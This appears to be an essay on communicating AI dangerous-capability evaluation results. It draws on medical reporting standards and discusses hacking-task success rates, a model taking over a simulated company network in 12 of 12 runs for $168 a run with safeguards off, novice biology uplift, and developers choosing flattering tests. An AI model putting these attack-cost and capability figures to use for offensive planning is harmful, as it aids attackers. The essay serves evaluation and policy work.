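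The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls the missing group the reference class. *Communicating study results to our patients* applies the idea to surgery for a broken collarbone, which cut by 79% the risk that the bone would fail to heal. The operation prevented that outcome in one patient in nine. Together, these figures imply that the risk fell from about 14 in 100 to about 3 in 100. But they describe the patients in one study, and a surgeon who tells a new patient "your risk will fall by 79%" is assuming that this patient resembles them.

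Words can mislead readers as much as percentages can. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* notes that one person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50%, and another at least 75%. The NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some British company networks. Two careful readers could differ considerably in how alarmed they are by that statement.

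### How much of this applies to AI

The findings on relative figures should apply almost unchanged to uplift trials, which have a treatment group and a control group like drug trials. An uplift ratio reported without the control group's success rate leaves out the baseline, as "25% lower risk" does.

Natural frequencies should help readers interpret scores for models working alone, because a score written as "12 of 12 runs" instead of "100%" shows how small the test was. They should help less than they do in medicine, because a patient can often assume some resemblance to the patients in a trial, while a company has much less reason to assume that its network resembles one that AISI built.

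Weather forecasts are a poorer comparison because people learn from experience roughly what a 30% chance of rain means, and anyone can check a forecast against the weather. But hardly any newspaper readers have experience with apprentice-level hacking tasks.

According to *Communicating uncertainty in seasonal and interannual climate forecasts in Europe*, people without training can use uncertain forecasts if the format suits the decision they face. From a test of AI hacking ability, a small business owner mainly needs to know whether to install security updates faster, and a success rate won't add much to a plain "yes". An official who sets a risk threshold needs the rate and the conditions under which it was measured.

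All of these studies concern medicine or the weather, so they can't show how strongly the wording of an AI figure would sway people. But the effect works on doctors, so it probably works on ministers too.

### Two models from medicine

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials, and many medical journals ask authors to follow it. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as survival, it recommends giving both the absolute and the relative effect. McCaslin and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their own standard.

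The advice addresses a common habit of reporting relative figures without the absolute ones. *Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics* cites a survey of four leading medical journals in which 68% of papers gave only the relative risk in the abstract. About half never gave the absolute risk at all. The article attacks cholesterol-lowering treatment, but these figures come from other researchers. Zhang and colleagues likewise left the two success rates out of the abstract of their biology study.

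CONSORT keeps the relative effect because readers can apply it to people with a different starting risk. If the operation cuts every patient's risk by 79%, someone who starts at 30% ends up at about 6%. This works only if the ratio is similar for everyone. In the biology study, the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 5.4 across tasks, so an official couldn't safely apply 4.16 to a new task.

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) adds a judgement about how far to trust the result. Its summary table has one row per outcome, with the risk in each group, the relative effect, the number of participants and a certainty rating of high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. The rating drops for bias, inconsistent or imprecise results, unpublished studies, or indirectness, meaning the study measured something other than what the reader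 wants to know.

Here is an example of such a table, on the question of how much mid-2025 models helped novices with practical laboratory work. The ratings are rough judgements, and a GRADE panel might disagree with them.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Relative effect (95% interval) | People | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer on a screen | about 5 in 100 | about 17 in 100 | odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | 57 | low |
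| All three core laboratory tasks | about 7 in 100 | about 5 in 100 | risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 153 | low |

The screen study loses one level of certainty because participants knew whether they had AI and only ten people answered the written questions. It loses another because answering questions isn't laboratory work. The laboratory trial loses two levels because its interval is so wide. A larger trial could fix that, but a larger screen study still wouldn't test laboratory work. GRADE tables include notes on each rating because studies can lose the same number of levels for different reasons. Both ratings would drop to very low if applied to the models of late 2026.

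### A statement to go with the number

An AI capability figure needs a little more explanation than a drug trial result, because evaluators build the tasks and set the conditions themselves. A short statement beside the figure should cover eight things.

| What to state | What a reader may otherwise assume |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators counted, how many, for which model and when | that the figure covers all tasks and today's models |
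| Which difficulty levels, and how they chose the tasks | that the tasks are typical of real attacks |
| The time, tokens and tools they allowed | that the model could not have done better |
| Whether safeguards were on or off | that any customer could get the same result |
| How the setting differed from a real target | that a real target would have fallen too |
| Who or what the comparison is with | that nobody could do this without AI |
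| The uncertainty, as a range of numbers | that the figure is exact |
| The most important thing the figure does not show | that the figure is the chance of harm |

The last row matters because a test result covers so little of what makes a capability dangerous. CSIS lists six things that evaluations should measure:

- the harmful outcome
- the attacker and what they already have
- the obstacle that the model removes
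- the change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required skill
- the obstacles that remain
- whether defenders benefit too

Most success rates for a model working alone address only part of the fourth.

AISI's post on time horizons already includes something close to such a statement. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing a hacking task that would take an expert 16 minutes, if the model has 2.5 million tokens and the task resembles those in AISI's suite.

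That sentence covers the model, the success rate, the difficulty, the token limit and the kind of task. It leaves out the safeguards, the number of tasks and the margin of error. Elsewhere in the post, AISI says its evidence doesn't show how well these abilities would work against defended systems. A reader who sees only the sentence will miss that caveat, but the sentence is much better than "16 minutes" alone.

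### Half of apprentice-level tasks

The statement for the 50% figure in AISI's Trends Report is below. Italics mark details that AISI and the government did not put beside the figure when they published it.

In the third quarter of 2025, the best models AISI tested succeeded in about 5 of every 10 attempts at hacking tasks suited to someone early in a security career, up from about 1 in 10 for the best models of late 2023. These were controlled tests, not attacks on real companies, and the figure does not show how often an ordinary user would succeed against a real target. It comes without the number of tasks, how AISI chose them, the token limit, the tools, or the safeguards. The margin of error and the success rate of people on the same tasks are also missing.

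AISI explains some of the method elsewhere in the report, including its usual ten runs per task and its formula for the error bar. A reader of the summary or the press release would have to look it up.

The most important missing figure is the number of tasks, because it determines the margin of error. AISI's July 2026 suite had 25 apprentice-level tasks. If the 50% figure also came from 25 tasks, and their success rates had a standard deviation of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 66%.

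AISI's choice of tasks is harder to summarise. Under one chart in the Trends Report, AISI describes the tasks as "representative subsets of our full suite". From this, readers can learn how the tasks relate to AISI's collection, but not how well they represent hacking, which is what readers want to know.

### Twelve of twelve

The next statement describes GPT-6.2 Astra's result on AISI's Zero Energy range. Most of it comes from Thesis9's account, one of the most careful in the press. The date and typical run time come from Constantin, and the 74% is the lower limit calculated from 12 successes in 12 runs. Italics mark the other details that Thesis9 leaves out.

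> In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra successfully attacked one simulated company network in 12 of 12 runs. This was AISI's hardest network, with no deliberately planted way in. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, with no internet access or human help. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team responded, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every run. *The token limit and the time human hackers would need are not given.* In repeats of this test, the success rate would very probably be above 74%. The result does not show how often the model would break into real companies.

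This statement has far fewer gaps than the one for the 50% figure, partly because AISI put the main conditions near the top of its announcement. A reader who wants the two missing details would have to look in the technical report. "One" is the most important word to keep when editing, because without it "12 of 12" sounds like 12 networks. The date matters too, because these figures go out of date quickly.

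### Novices 4.16 times as accurate

The statement for the biology study is based on the paper's main text and its appendix on study design. Italics mark details that neither source reports for the overall result.

> Novices with AI gave correct answers about 17 times in 100, compared with about 5 in 100 for novices with only the internet. If the 5 in 100 is right, the true figure with AI is probably between 12 and 27 in 100. *The number of correct answers and the margin of error for each group are not given.* Ten people answered written questions and 47 did coding tasks, making roughly 450 attempts in all. The tasks came from eight sets of difficult biology problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task and could use several leading models from mid-2025, with the usual safeguards on. On three of the four tests that experts also took, novices with AI did better than the experts.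 All the work was on a computer, and the result does not show whether a novice could make a virus.

The 450 is the number of tasks in each set multiplied by the number of people assigned to each task. It is a better measure of the study's size than the number of participants, 57, but answers from the same ten people are related, so they provide less evidence than 450 independent results would.

The range of 12 to 27 comes from applying the published interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, to a control rate of 5%. It slightly understates the uncertainty because the 5% is also an estimate, but it gives the reader a result in correct answers rather than an odds ratio.

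The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is good support for the final sentence.

### Readers skip caveats

Each of these statements is over 100 words long, and most people will read only the first sentence. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) points out that people often ignore even short guides that translate phrases such as "very unlikely" into numbers. In its experiment with 924 participants, one format put the numbers in brackets right after the phrase.

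Evaluators can do something similar by putting the most important conditions in the same sentence as the figure. The three headlines could have been:

- Best AI models succeed in half of attempts at beginners' hacking tests
- AI takes over one simulated company in 12 of 12 tries, with nobody defending it
- AI raises novices' score on hard biology tasks from 5 in 100 to 17 in 100

None of these is much longer than a normal headline. The survey of doctors suggests that the wording of that one sentence can matter a lot.

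However, an evaluator can't stop an editor from cutting "with nobody defending it". Editors also have reason to choose "four times as accurate" over 17 in 100, because it sounds more exciting and most people in the statin trial preferred that type of figure.

Long lists of caveats can also mislead the people who do read them. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes focus groups that looked at a table of uncertainties, with plus and minus signs for the direction of each. The least specialised group found it confusing and thought the pluses and minuses cancelled out. Some conditions in Zero Energy helped the model and others held it back, so a full list could easily have the same effect. The statement should therefore name the one or two conditions that probably mattered most, even though choosing them relies on the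 evaluator's judgement.

### The details could help attackers

Most of the eight items are harmless to publish, since a criminal learns nothing useful from the number of tasks or the width of an interval. When a detail is sensitive, evaluators can follow STREAM and have an independent body vouch for it, though readers then have to trust that body. CSIS recommends that developers disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions or trade secrets.

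Whether to report the cost of a run is a harder question. A figure like "$168 to take over a company network" helps defenders understand the threat, but it also shows criminals that they can afford a method they had assumed was out of reach. AISI was probably right to publish the figure, because access to the strongest version of the model is restricted and companies need to know how cheap an attack has become. The case for publishing would be weaker for a model that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

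### Developers can choose flattering tasks

A developer could fill in all eight items honestly and still mislead people through its choice of test. On Irregular's isolated challenges, GPT-6 Astra received two scores of 100% and a score of 52% for evading detection. A company could publish one of the 100% scores to impress security customers, or the 52% to reassure a regulator.

Scores vary just as widely among tests of a model's ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, 39.0% on the version rebuilt with recent flaws, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test.

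McCaslin and colleagues describe similar behaviour in reports on general ability, where companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks or compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. They also point to Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

The second item in the statement, how the developer chose the tasks, is the best defence against cherry-picking. A developer that picked its tasks after seeing the results would have to admit it or lie, and a lie carries legal risk. The developer should also state how many other tests it ran on the same kind of danger. Most readers would be suspicious if it had run three tests and reported one. Developers could go further and name their main test before running it, as medical researchers do with a primary endpoint.

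But outsiders can't count tests that a developer doesn't disclose. A company can also run trials in private, find out which test suits it, and then name that test in advance. Only an auditor with access to the company's records could catch this. A developer that sincerely chooses an easy test and says so has also complied in full.

### A shared set of tasks would wear out

If every developer had to use the same tasks, none could pick flattering ones, and readers could compare models directly. But a good shared test might last only a few months, and models beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

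Evaluators could share a rule for choosing tasks instead of a fixed set of tasks. The rebuilt ExploitBench comes close to this, because it uses flaws from the previous three months. A body such as CAISI could apply the rule every quarter and test every new model on the latest set. Developers couldn't train on the answers far in advance, and the statement beside the score would hardly need to change.

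The rule would keep the tasks fresh but not equally hard. If software makers use AI to remove the easy flaws before release, the remaining flaws will be harder to exploit, and scores could fall while models improve. Running one old model on every new set would help separate the two effects. If that model scored 40% in one quarter and 30% in the next, the tasks would probably have become harder. But this stops working once the old model scores close to zero, and its developer may withdraw it before then.

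Cyber ranges are the most realistic tests and the hardest to renew. New software flaws appear every week and can supply new tasks, but AISI took five months to build the Zero Energy range. Nobody can replace a range like that every quarter without far more money and staff.
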